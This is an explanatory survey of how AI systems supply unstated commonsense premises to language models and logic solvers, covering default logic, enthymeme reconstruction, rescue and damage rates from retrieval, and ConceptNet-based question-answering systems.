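# Adding Commonsense Facts to Language-Model Reasoning: Knowledge Graphs, Retrieval and Their Risks

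## What an unstated premise is and how a system can supply it

In artificial intelligence, commonsense reasoning means drawing the conclusions that any reader would draw from a description that leaves most things out. Writers omit facts they expect readers to know, such as that a dropped glass breaks, that dogs have lungs, and that books cannot read. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation, was already arguing in 1961 that a translation program would need practical knowledge of this kind. For example, German uses different verbs for "the electrician is working" and "the telephone is working", but neither sentence contains the reason. Language models pick up much of this knowledge from their training text but do not always apply it, and programs that reason by strict logical rules have none of it. Researchers have therefore built many systems that look for the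 missing fact and add it.

### An inference that stalls

The example below simplifies a problem on which Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, tested a language model coupled to a logic program.

- Premise 1: A person who reads a book gains knowledge.
- Premise 2: Anyone who gains knowledge becomes smarter.
- Premise 3: Harry read the book *Walden*.
- Conclusion: Harry is smarter than before.

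Nearly everyone accepts the conclusion. In the experiment, the language model GPT-4 translated each sentence into a logical formula, and Prover9, a program that searches for proofs, returned "Uncertain". Premise 1 is about persons and books, but no formula stated that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. Prover9 treats "Harry" only as a label. The formulas are all true in a world where Harry is a parrot that has learned nothing, so they cannot guarantee that Harry is smarter. Adding Person(Harry) and Book(Walden) rules out such worlds, and the answer changes to "True".

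The two added facts were missing for different reasons. Readers assume that Harry is a person, though the text never states it. The text does state that *Walden* is a book, but GPT-4 omitted this when translating the text into formulas. The program outputs "Uncertain" in either case, so the output alone doesn't show whether the text left a premise unstated or the formulas contain a mistake.

Some terms make it easier to keep such cases apart. An explicit premise is a statement that the text gives. An implicit premise is one that the conclusion depends on and the text leaves out. A supplied premise is a fact or rule that a system adds to fill the gap, whether or not it is true. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they are, and a solver, such as Prover9, is a program that decides by exact rules whether logical formulas entail a conclusion. Cotnareanu, Roverato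 and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, write the possible results as a function. For premises P and a claim Q, the value is:

- True, if P entails Q;
- False, if P entails not-Q;
- Unknown, if P entails neither.

*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) describes the two checks a solver usually uses to reach this result. The solver first looks for a way to make P and not-Q true together. If there is none, P entails Q. It then looks for a way to make P and Q true together. If there is none, P entails not-Q. In Harry's case both searches succeed, one with the parrot and one with an ordinary reader, so the value is Unknown.

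### Five steps from gap to answer

Systems that supply premises detect that one is missing, find candidate facts, select among them, insert the chosen ones and infer the answer. Some designs merge or repeat these steps, but an error in any of the five can make the answer wrong.

A solver returns "unknown" when the premises don't settle a conclusion. It also returns "unknown" for "Harry enjoyed *Walden*", which should stay unknown because no commonsense fact settles it. A language model working in plain text gives no such signal unless someone asks for one. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) shows responses to mathematics problems that lack a necessary condition. The older, non-reasoning models soon pointed out the omission. The reasoning models of early 2025, which write long chains of thought before answering, produced very long responses and then answered anyway, in one case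 from an assumption the model had made up. These are only a few sample responses from models that have since been replaced, but the difficulty is general. A system has to tell whether any reader would supply the missing premise or only the person asking can.

A system can get candidate facts from a knowledge graph, from retrieval, or from the language model itself. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of two things and the relation between them, such as (desk, AtLocation, classroom). ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts, is the usual choice for common sense. Triples are short and easy to search, but a graph holds only what someone put into it, and a bare triple can't record exceptions. Retrieval means searching a document collection or the web and adding the passages found to the model's input. This gives access to far more facts, but each comes in a passage with a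 lot of other text. The model's own knowledge is what it can state without any added text.

A language model needs only a prompt to supply an unstated premise from its own knowledge. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes this approach for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise. The researchers gave the model DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked for one, two or three intermediate statements linking them. They used the same method to produce unhelpful statements, which leave the claim unsupported or contradict it. Since a model can evidently write plausible statements for either side, the fact that it linked a premise to a claim is weak evidence that the link is sound.

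A system has to select among the facts it finds because any search brings back more than the question needs. A good candidate is both true and relevant to the question. "Thoreau was born in Massachusetts" is true but doesn't help with Harry's case, so it is a distractor. A corrupted passage states something false, by accident or by design.

The system must then add the chosen premise in a form that the rest of the problem can use. For a language model, this is text added to the input. For a solver, it is a formula, where small differences in wording matter. In one failure that Olausson and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5 translated "four sides" as FourSides in one premise and FourSided in the next. The solver treated these as unrelated properties, so it could not conclude that squares are shapes.

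Either a solver or a language model can carry out the final inference. On ProofWriter, a set of short synthetic logic puzzles, GPT-4 with the solver answered 98.3% correctly, 26 percentage points more than GPT-4 reasoning in words. On FOLIO, which human experts wrote, GPT-4 with the solver scored 72.5% and GPT-4 alone scored 75.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unstated facts, such as that Harry is a person, were one cause of the solver's trouble on FOLIO, along with details lost in translation and formulas with faulty syntax.

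### When a supplied premise is wrong

Classical logic, which most solvers are based on, cannot retract a conclusion. It has a property called monotony, which means that if some premises entail a conclusion, the same premises with anything added still entail it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Non-monotonic Logic*, 2001).

Suppose a text mentions a bird named Tweety, and a system supplies the premise "all birds fly". The solver concludes that Tweety flies. The text then adds that Tweety is a penguin, and the system supplies "all penguins are birds" and "no penguin flies". A person would drop the earlier conclusion, but in classical logic "Tweety flies" still follows, and so does "Tweety does not fly".

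The damage does not stop at Tweety, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement whatever. The usual proof is short, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century:

1. Tweety flies. Therefore Tweety flies or Paris is in Peru, since an "or" statement is true if either part is.
2. Tweety does not fly.
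3. Therefore Paris is in Peru.

Contradictory premises can never all be true together, so both of a solver's searches fail for any claim, and a program that stops after the first will report "True" for every question. ARGOS, a system that adds missing rules to a solver, is designed on the assumption that supplied facts never contradict the text. Cotnareanu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the answer does not depend on which commonsense facts the system chooses. But large stores of information commonly acquire contradictions from data-entry mistakes and from combining several sources, and no general procedure can detect all of them.

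The trouble with "all birds fly" is the word "all". Listing the exceptions in the rule ("all birds except penguins, ostriches, kiwis, chicks, birds with broken wings...") never finishes. Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, uses a weaker kind of rule. A default has three parts, a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion:

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

The rule lets us conclude that x flies if x is a bird and nothing available shows that x does not fly. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, the rule yields "Tweety flies". If we also know that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the second condition fails, so the rule does not apply and no contradiction arises. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

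Defaults can still conflict. If "penguins usually do not fly" is also a default, it conflicts with "birds usually fly", and the standard remedy is to prefer the rule about the more specific class, here penguins. This remedy fails when neither class contains the other. In a well-known example, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican; Quakers are usually pacifists, and Republicans usually are not. A cautious reasoner concludes nothing about Nixon's pacifism, while a bolder one treats either conclusion as permissible. Much of common sense about people and customs involves conflicts like this, which specificity cannot resolve.

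A default rule also can't account for an exception that is missing from both the text and the system. If Tweety is a penguin but neither includes that fact, the default rule leads to the same false conclusion as the strict one.

Language models follow neither scheme and have no fixed rule for when a new statement may overturn an old conclusion. True text can lead them to abandon a right answer. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answer questions unaided and then reconsider its answers after reading retrieved passages. Asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, the model first answered Anne Boleyn, which is correct. The top passage named Anne Boleyn as the second wife but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to Anne of Cleves, whereas a solver would have kept the original conclusion.

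### Several premises at once

Many questions depend on more than one unstated fact. If a system supplies five premises, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Errors in premises are seldom independent. Premises for one question usually concern the same subject and come from the same source, so a misreading of the subject can make them all wrong. The chance that all five premises are right ranges from 75%, if no two errors ever occur in the same set, to 95%, if errors always occur together. Clustered errors therefore make a long chain of premises somewhat safer than the independent calculation suggests.

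They also make errors harder to catch, because a second opinion on a premise helps only if it goes wrong on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models did so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models answering wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

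Those figures concern different models on the same question. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined one model across several questions, which is closer to one model writing five premises. It found no detectable pattern of shared errors when the answers came from independent draws, but it did find one when the questions shared a random seed or a prompt with the same worked examples. Five premises written in a single response share a prompt, so it is safer to assume their errors cluster somewhat, though none of these studies measured premises. Self-consistency, which means asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer, removes errors that vary between attempts but not a false claim that the model repeats every time.

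An error in one of the five premises does not always produce a wrong answer. If a solver's proof does not need the false premise, the error does not affect the answer, provided that the premise contradicts nothing else. A second route may also lead to the same conclusion. A false premise can even support a true conclusion. For example, "whales are fish, and fish live in water" leads to the correct answer about where whales live. The chance of a right answer may therefore be higher than 0.77, which is the chance that all five premises are right.

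### Counting rescues and damage

Since added facts can correct answers and spoil them, a fair account needs both counts. Let *a* be a model's accuracy without added facts. Of the questions it then gets wrong, the rescue rate *r* is the share that it gets right with the facts. Of the questions it gets right unaided, the damage rate *d* is the share that it gets wrong with them. It follows that:

new accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *a*·*d*

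Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that *r* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.05. Out of 100 questions, a model that starts at 70% accuracy corrects 9 of its 30 wrong answers and loses 3.5 of its 70 right ones, so it ends at 75.5%. A model that starts at 95% corrects 1.5 of its 5 wrong answers and loses 4.75 of its 95 right ones, so it ends at about 91.8%. The same facts help the weaker model and hurt the stronger one. Gains and losses cancel when the starting accuracy *a* equals *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is about 86% here.

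Average accuracy doesn't show how many answers a system corrects and how many it breaks. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues give the example of two systems that each raise accuracy by 3 points. One corrects 3% of answers and breaks none, while the other corrects 13% but turns 10% from right to wrong.

Their own experiment covered 25,870 questions and three ways of searching Wikipedia. They report repairs and harms as shares of all questions. The table converts these shares into rescue and damage rates and adds the break-even accuracy calculated from the formula.

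| Search method | Accuracy without passages | Accuracy with passages | Rescue rate | Damage rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by meaning (DPR) | 47.4% | 53.7% | 17.7% | 6.4% | 73% |
| Matching by words (BM25) | 47.4% | 54.6% | 20.1% | 7.0% | 74% |
| BM25, then a second model reorders the results | 47.4% | 57.8% | 25.5% | 6.5% | 80% |

Better search raised the rescue rate by half but barely changed the damage rate. The researchers also trained a model to predict, before each revision, whether it would help. With DPR, using this model gave an accuracy of 54.9%, compared with 56.7% for a perfect predictor, and it still allowed 46% of the harmful revisions.

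The break-even column can't be used to predict results for stronger models, because *r* and *d* change with the model and the material. *TILES* (2026), a test of frontier models on business tasks, includes control tasks that models already solve about 96% of the time without added context. On these, retrieval added a statistically insignificant 0.5 points, whereas the illustrative rates would predict a loss. On tasks built so that no model could know the answer beforehand, models started at about 23% and retrieval added 64.3 points, which requires a rescue rate above 80%. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), a test on fusion science, retrieval also helped more where the starting score was lower. It raised the smaller model Gemma 4 from 34.7 to 48.5, but GPT-5.4 only from 63.2 to about 64.

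Added documents can also hurt a model that scores far below 86% without them. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 64.2 with no documents and 53.7 with the full set. The model therefore lost at least 16% of its correct answers when it was given the documents, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes.

Chance inflates both rates. If a model answers certain questions correctly half the time, running it again with nothing added will appear to rescue half of its wrong answers and damage half of its right ones. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) shows one way to control for this. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether research ideas were novel, with and without retrieved papers, and retrieval turned 22 correct verdicts wrong. To study the cause, they kept only ideas that the model had judged correctly in all three calls without retrieval and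 incorrectly in all three with it. When the model wrongly rejected a novel idea, it had matched each component to a different retrieved paper and judged the whole a plain synthesis. Without the papers, it had often recognised the same components as familiar but still judged the combination new.

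## Reconstructing arguments with unstated premises

Students of rhetoric noticed long before anyone built a solver that speakers leave out parts of their arguments. An argument with an unstated part is called an enthymeme, and the missing part can be a premise or the conclusion. In Aristotle's example of a missing premise, a speaker who wants to show that the athlete Doreius has won a contest with a crown for a prize need only mention that he won at the Olympics, because everyone knows that Olympic victors receive crowns.

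A missing conclusion is usually easy to restore. If an advertisement's premises are that bigger burgers are better and that Burger King's burgers are bigger, the only obvious conclusion is that Burger King's burgers are better, and the premises entail it. A missing premise is harder to restore because many different premises would complete the same argument.

### Whether there is a hidden premise to find

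Aristotle thought speakers leave premises unstated because their listeners can supply them. The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, doubts that this is what usually happens. In samples of real arguments, the stated premises entailed the conclusion in only 6% of those from scholarly books and 7.7% of those from calls to radio shows. If every such gap is a missing premise, people leave one out more than nine times in ten without noticing. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, recalls working out that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road. He was not aware of having skipped a premise, and he can't have done it to spare an audience, since he was reasoning to himself.

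Hitchcock concludes that in general no premise is missing. On this view, people look for one because they wrongly think that a conclusion can follow only by formal logic. "Tomorrow is Tuesday" follows from "today is Monday" without another premise. Someone who draws that conclusion reasons according to the rule "if today is Monday, tomorrow is Tuesday" but does not use the rule as a second premise. Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise shows why some rules have to remain unstated. The Tortoise accepts A and "if A, then Z", but will not accept Z until Achilles adds the premise "if A, and if A then Z, then Z". It then demands another premise to justify that step, and so on without end.

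Trudy Govier argues in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that some arguments do have gaps, but that a critic can identify them only after deciding what kind of argument each one is and what that kind requires. Two careful critics may therefore disagree about whether anything is missing.

This matters little to a solver, which needs the rule as a formula however philosophers classify it, but it matters a good deal for evaluation. If the writer had no particular sentence in mind, there is no original premise to score a system's reconstruction against. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) asked trained annotators to look for enthymemes in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. The annotators' agreement on whether a tweet contained one was 0.516, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It ranged from 0.32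 to 0.76 between batches, and the researchers attributed most of that variation to who was annotating.

### How far a supplied generalisation should reach

Critics who agree that an argument has a missing premise must still decide how general to make it. Hitchcock's example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. One possible premise is "anything no more dangerous than a second thing should have the same legal status as that thing". A critic could object that driving is no more dangerous than cycling, which needs no licence, yet nobody would abolish driving licences. That objection seems unfair, because the speaker probably meant something closer to "any recreational drug that is no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal".

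Hitchcock's policy is to supply the most general premise that is plausible in the context. Govier objects that a broad premise is useful to a critic because it goes beyond what the arguer said, and that the arguer may never have accepted it. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, adds a logical objection. If some mild drug ought to stay illegal for another reason, the general rule that mild drugs should be legal is false, but the narrower claim about marijuana may still be true. The critic has then refuted a premise that the argument didn't need. A critic who wants to test the strongest version of an argument should therefore switch to the narrower premise whenever the broader one fails, but this approach runs into trouble if the critic keeps narrowing the premise.

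### The premise that closes any gap

Adding the premise "if P, then C" to any argument with premises P and conclusion C makes the argument valid. Hitchcock's example is "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia", which becomes valid with the added premise "if two plus two equals four, then Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer ...". In standard logic this premise is also true, because an if-then statement counts as true whenever its second part is. But showing that it is true requires showing that Ulan Bator is the capital, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

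Asking for the most plausible premise doesn't help, as Burke points out. For any candidate premise X:

P and X together entail C exactly when X entails "if P, then C".

So "if P, then C" is true in every situation where X is true, and perhaps in others. It is therefore at least as probable as any other premise that makes the argument valid. A system that searched for the most probable such premise, and assigned probabilities consistently, could never find one more probable than this uninformative conditional.

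Burke advises adding an unstated premise only if you accept it yourself, and otherwise judging the step from premise P to conclusion C directly. A supplied premise thus needs support from outside the argument, because the logical check shows only that no premise is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk instead required their annotators to fit each reconstruction to a recognised pattern of reasoning, such as an appeal to someone in a position to know.

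Reconstructing an argument means recovering what the writer meant, which can be false. One tweet argues that an injection was not a classic vaccine because a woman fell ill with the disease she had been vaccinated against. The annotated premise is that anyone who falls ill with a disease after being vaccinated against it did not receive a classic vaccine. This premise completes the argument and is probably what the writer believed, but it is false because no vaccine protects everyone who takes it. A system that adds premises to reach correct answers therefore also has to check whether they are true.

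### An early generator and its human judges

Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan (2021), in *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models*, were among the first to have a language model write the missing premise. The largest collection of enthymemes with written-out premises had about 1,700 examples, too few to train on, so they trained BART, a model far smaller than today's, on some 50,000 short stories. BART received the beginning and end of each story and learned to write the middle, using examples in which a person had explained how one led to the other. They then gave it a premise and a claim in place of the beginning and end. A second version also received a guess at what the people in the opening sentence intended. The guess came from PARA-COMET, a model trained on a graph of everyday social facts.

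Crowdworkers then judged 150 of the results, with three workers judging each one. They called a premise plausible if it was grammatical, relevant, consistent with common sense and enough to complete the argument.

| Test set | Trained on stories only | With PARA-COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Debate claims with written-out links | 50% | 58% |
| Online debate forum | 48% | 66% |
| Short argumentative texts | 38% | 56% |

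Adding common sense raised the number of plausible premises from 68 to 90, but even the better version failed two times in five. The figures also don't distinguish false premises from true ones that leave the gap in the argument open. For the argument "vaccinations save lives, so vaccination should be mandatory for all children", the better version generated the premise that vaccinations are the best way to prevent childhood diseases. That is reasonable to believe, but it doesn't explain why the best method should be mandatory. A solver would have caught this gap, while the crowdworkers were better placed to catch false premises.

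### Feng and Hunter's pipeline

*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, by Xuyao Feng and Anthony Hunter, uses a five-step pipeline with a solver in place of the crowdworkers.

1. DeepSeek v3.2 writes the short statements that link the premise to the claim.
2. A parser turns every sentence into a graph of its meaning, in a notation called Abstract Meaning Representation. Concepts are the nodes, and labelled links show who does what to whom. The graph drops tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural.
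3. A translator turns each graph into a formula. "The boy does not want to go" becomes arg0(want, boy) ∧ ¬(arg1(want, go) ∧ arg0(go, boy)), where arg0 usually marks the subject of a verb and arg1 its object.
4. A matching program looks for parts of the claim that mean nearly the same as parts of the premises. It compares "tiger move" with "tiger walk", finds a similarity of 0.85 out of 1, and replaces both with the same letter, x₁, because the score is above a set threshold. If a second model is confident that two parts conflict, as with a sleeping and a walking tiger, one becomes the negation of the other.
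5. A solver checks whether the premises could be true and the claim false.

For "a tiger is walking in the cage" and "a tiger is moving", the solver receives x₁ ∧ x₂ as the premise and x₁ as the claim, so the claim follows. The fourth step keeps the solver from treating FourSides and FourSided as unrelated, but it makes the logic much looser. The formulas contain only "and" and "not", so an ordinary intermediate statement just adds variables to the premises, and a simple claim follows once each of its variables has a match there. Nothing checks that the second statement in a chain follows from the first.

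The prompt in the first step asks for a helpful chain, which leads to the claim, and an unhelpful one, which leads away from it. DeepSeek wrote both kinds for ARCT, a dataset of debate arguments, and ANLI, a dataset of story beginnings and endings like those used to train BART. Each item in both datasets already had one helpful and one unhelpful link. In ARCT, for example, the claim that comment sections have not failed has the helpful link "comments sections are a welcome distraction from my work" and the unhelpful link "comments sections always distract me from my work".

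Each item became two test cases with the same premise and claim. The correct answer was "entailment" with the helpful chain and "non-entailment" with the unhelpful one. A perfect score would show that the pipeline can identify whether a chain was meant to support the claim, but it would not show whether a claim such as "comment sections have failed" is true.

The table shows how often the pipeline found an entailment in 250 cases per dataset where that was the expected answer.

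| Dataset | No added premise | Dataset's own premise | One DeepSeek statement | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 49.6% | 52.0% | 62.4% | 66.0% | 71.6% |
| ARCT | 27.6% | 29.2% | 48.0% | 49.6% | 56.0% |

In the first column, where no premise has been added, the claim should rarely follow, because these arguments have a gap. Yet on ANLI it "followed" half the time, because the loose matching closed the gap by itself. Adding the premises that people wrote raised the rate by only about two points, while adding three statements from DeepSeek raised it by 22 and 28. The difference is probably due to wording. DeepSeek was given the claim and wrote statements to support it. The prompt told it not to repeat the claim, but the matching program accepts near-synonyms. More statements also give the program more letters to match.

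Three statements rescued at least 44% of the failures on ANLI and 39% on ARCT. Measuring the damage rate would require claims that do not follow, each paired with a chain written to support it. The experiment had no such cases, because its non-entailment cases all used chains written to lead to a different conclusion.

Scores that cover both entailment and non-entailment are less impressive. The researchers report F1, which combines the share of true entailments the pipeline found with the share of its "entailment" answers that were right. With equal numbers of each kind, always answering "entailment" would score 0.67. With three statements, the pipeline's best entailment score was 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT. Its best non-entailment scores were higher, at 0.75 and 0.72. However, the researchers chose the best threshold for each score on the same items they reported. They also note that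 they tested a choice between fixed candidates, not unrestricted generation.

### Premises written to fit a known answer

Feng and Hunter (2026) extended their work in August with *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, in which they told DeepSeek in advance how the premise and claim were related. They used 112 short argumentative texts in which experts had marked which statements support or attack which others. They relabelled support as "entailment" and attack as "contradiction". They labelled pairs with no marked relation "neutral" if a language-inference model was at least 99% confident that the two statements were unrelated. The test used 140 pairs of each kind.

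In one pair, the premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. DeepSeek was told that the premise supports the claim, and it wrote a chain from odour to poor decomposition, harmful gases, polluted air, damaged health and inadequate waste management. The sixth and last statement was that inadequate management makes landfills a bad solution, which repeats the claim. Any argument becomes trivially valid when its conclusion is added to its premises. DeepSeek did this so often that the researchers discarded the sixth statement every time.

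The pipeline then inferred the relation from the formulas without seeing the label. It was right for 42.6% of pairs with no added premise, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four, but accuracy fell slightly with a fifth. Guessing would give 33%.

This does show that the method can sometimes turn a relation a reader has already recognised into explicit steps that someone could inspect and dispute. It also gives a measure of parsing and matching errors, since the solver failed to recover the answer in more than 40% of pairs even though DeepSeek had it when writing the premises.

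The accuracy can't show that a premise supports a claim, because the label was an input. It also doesn't carry over to new text, where nobody has marked the relations. Separately, the pipeline found an entailment or a contradiction in 37% of the neutral pairs, even though they received no added premises. A useful control would give DeepSeek the wrong label for each pair and count how often the solver's verdict matched it. If the verdict matched about as often as it does with the right label, it would only reflect the instruction in the prompt.

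## ConceptNet facts in commonsense question answering

In Feng and Hunter's experiments, DeepSeek wrote premises for a claim it had already read, so it could shape them to fit the claim. Facts in a knowledge graph don't have this problem, because people recorded them before anyone asked the question. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers often added common sense to a language model by connecting it to such a graph, and scores on multiple-choice tests rose. In later experiments, the same systems sometimes did about as well with scrambled facts, or with facts about a different question.

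### Stores of everyday facts

Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the oldest large store of everyday knowledge, in 1984. Its staff wrote the contents by hand as logical rules, which a solver can use directly. Open Mind Common Sense, which started at the MIT Media Lab in 1999, instead asked volunteers on the web for plain sentences, and ConceptNet grew out of that collection. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a later version that also draws on expert-made resources and on games whose players contribute facts. ATOMIC, a 2018 graph of everyday events, has nine if-then relations for matters such as causes and effects, according to *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020), the overview of a commonsense competition.

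ConceptNet is large but sparse. Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2021), in *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*, counted 3.0 million English triples over 1.1 million concepts, an average of fewer than three per concept. About 74% of the triples come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, so many of them describe relations between words, such as synonyms and derived forms, rather than how the world works. Only 0.3% of the triples involve a negation.

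Liu and colleagues also compared ConceptNet with a collection of word associations, in which more than 90,000 people gave the first words that came to mind for some 12,000 cues. ConceptNet contained only 15% of the links that people made. For example, people link "water" directly to "garden", but the shortest path between them in ConceptNet takes two steps. *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* (2018) calls such stores "necessarily incomplete" and proposes searching the web for each question. Another remedy is to have a language model write the missing rule.

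### A test made from the graph

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) used ConceptNet to build a test of 12,247 questions. Crowdworkers saw one concept, such as "river", and three others that have the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". They wrote one question for each of these three, with that concept as the only right answer. For "bridge", the question asks where to stand on a river to see falling water without getting wet. The workers then added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet with the same relation to "river" and one of their own.

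This procedure makes the triple behind a question useless for answering it. Four of the five options have the same relation to "river", so the triple can't single out the bridge. Choosing the bridge depends on knowing that it holds people above the water, and the procedure doesn't ensure that ConceptNet contains this fact. The workers also didn't see the relation, and some questions aren't about it. Talmor and colleagues mention one that came from a triple about location but asks what audiences clap for.

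On a sample of 100 questions, the majority vote of five people was correct 88.9% of the time. Guessing gives 20%. BERT-large, the best model tested, scored 55.9% after training on part of the question set, and 92.3% when random concepts replaced the difficult wrong options. BERT could therefore already separate related answers from unrelated ones, but it had trouble choosing among several related ones. Retrieval didn't solve this. A reading model given 500 Google snippets per question scored 32.0%, while a model of similar age without snippets scored 34.1%.

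### From a question to a score

*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a design that later systems refined. Its example question is "Where do adults use glue sticks?", with options that include "classroom", "office" and "desk drawer". All three are plausible places to find a glue stick, so the answer, "office", depends on the word "adults". The system processes each option separately, in four steps.

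1. **Linking.** The program matches words in the question and the option to the names of ConceptNet concepts, here "adult", "glue stick" and "office". The matching is crude. In a question about what sort of pain comes from sitting too close to the television, it picks up "sort" as a concept, and it can't tell which sense of "close" applies.
2. **Extraction.** The program collects the paths in ConceptNet that join the question's concepts to the option's. A useful path for "office" might run from "adult" to "work" to "office". KagNet allows paths of up to three triples, estimates how plausible each triple is, multiplies the estimates along a path and drops the paths that score too low. About two thirds survive.
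3. **Encoding.** A graph neural network turns the collected concepts and relations, called a subgraph, into a list of numbers.
4. **Scoring.** A small classifier combines those numbers with the language model's own representation of the question and option, and outputs a score. The option with the highest score is the answer.

The third step needs more explanation. Each concept starts with a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The network then updates all the vectors in rounds. In simplified form, the update for a concept *t* is:

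new vector of *t* = old vector of *t* + *f*(sum over neighbours *s* of weight(*s*, *t*) × message(*s*, *t*))

The message depends on the neighbour's vector and on the relation between the two concepts. The weight sets how much that neighbour counts, and *f* is a small function that the network learns. After one round the vector for "office" reflects "work", and after two it also reflects "adult", because the first round added information from "adult" to the vector for "work". The network then pools the vectors into one for the whole subgraph. Training adjusts all of these quantities using only the correct answers to several thousand questions, without labels for which facts a person would have used.

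After its rounds of updating, KagNet uses a second network to process each path as a sequence, and it learns which paths to weight most. *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (2020) introduces MHGRN, which combines the two ideas by passing messages along whole multi-step paths.

*QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) made two further changes. Searching three steps out from a question's concepts returns more than 400 concepts on average, many of them distractors, so QA-GNN searches two steps out, uses a language model to score how well each concept fits the question, and keeps the best 200. It also adds the question itself to the graph as a node, joined to the concepts it mentions, so that the text and the facts can influence each other in every round.

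The organisers of CommonsenseQA keep the official test answers secret, so researchers compared systems on 1,241 questions that Lin and colleagues had set aside from the training data. Yasunaga and colleagues report these "in-house" scores using the same language model, RoBERTa-large from 2019. It scored 68.7% without a graph, 69.0% with KagNet, 71.1% with MHGRN and 73.4% with QA-GNN.

QA-GNN answered about 59 more questions correctly than RoBERTa, a gain of 4.7 points. RoBERTa got 31.3% of the questions wrong, so QA-GNN corrected at least 15% of RoBERTa's errors, and more if it missed any questions that RoBERTa had answered correctly.

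QA-GNN's most interesting gains came on questions with a negation, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 58.8%. KagNet gained nothing on these questions, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that its linking step ignores words such as "not", which can lead it to the opposite answer. One question asks what a round brush is an example of if it is *not* used for hair. RoBERTa answered "hair brush" with or without the "not". QA-GNN answered "art supply" and changed to "hair brush" when the researchers removed the negation, though it failed on a double negation.

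Early results suggested that better language models would benefit less from the graph. KagNet added 1.3 points to BERT-large on the in-house test. When Lin and colleagues used RoBERTa's representations instead, KagNet raised accuracy on the official development questions only from 77.47% to 77.56%.

### A counter that matches the networks

In *GNN Is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pruned KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN to find which parts of these networks matter for accuracy. All three stayed accurate after pruning, which removes the weights a network can do without. Pruning removed almost all of the weights that process the concepts' starting vectors, which represent what each concept means, and in QA-GNN it also removed the weights that process the relevance scores. It kept a large share of the weights that encode each relation's type and the role of the concepts at its two ends.

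The researchers then built a replacement, the Graph Soft Counter, from what was left. For each link in the subgraph, it computes one number between 0 and 1, using only the relation type and the roles of the two ends (question concept, option concept, other concept or question node). The counter adds these numbers along the links in two rounds, and the total at the question node becomes the graph's score. The system adds this to RoBERTa's score for the option.

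| System | Trainable parameters in the graph part | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | none | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.0% | – |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5% | 70.3% |

OpenBookQA is a four-option test of elementary science. Wang and colleagues took the scores in the first four rows from Yasunaga and colleagues without re-running those systems, and QA-GNN's CommonsenseQA score varied by about a point between runs. The counter's lead on CommonsenseQA is therefore small, but it almost certainly does as well as a network with nearly a thousand times as many parameters.

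The counter has no access to what a triple states. If ConceptNet linked "whale" to "office" by AtLocation, that triple would receive the same number as one linking "glue stick" to "office". The counter uses only the number and types of links between the question and an option, and "office" has many links to the things adults do. Lin and colleagues had already suggested that short, dense connections might be a sign of a plausible answer, and in this test they evidently are.

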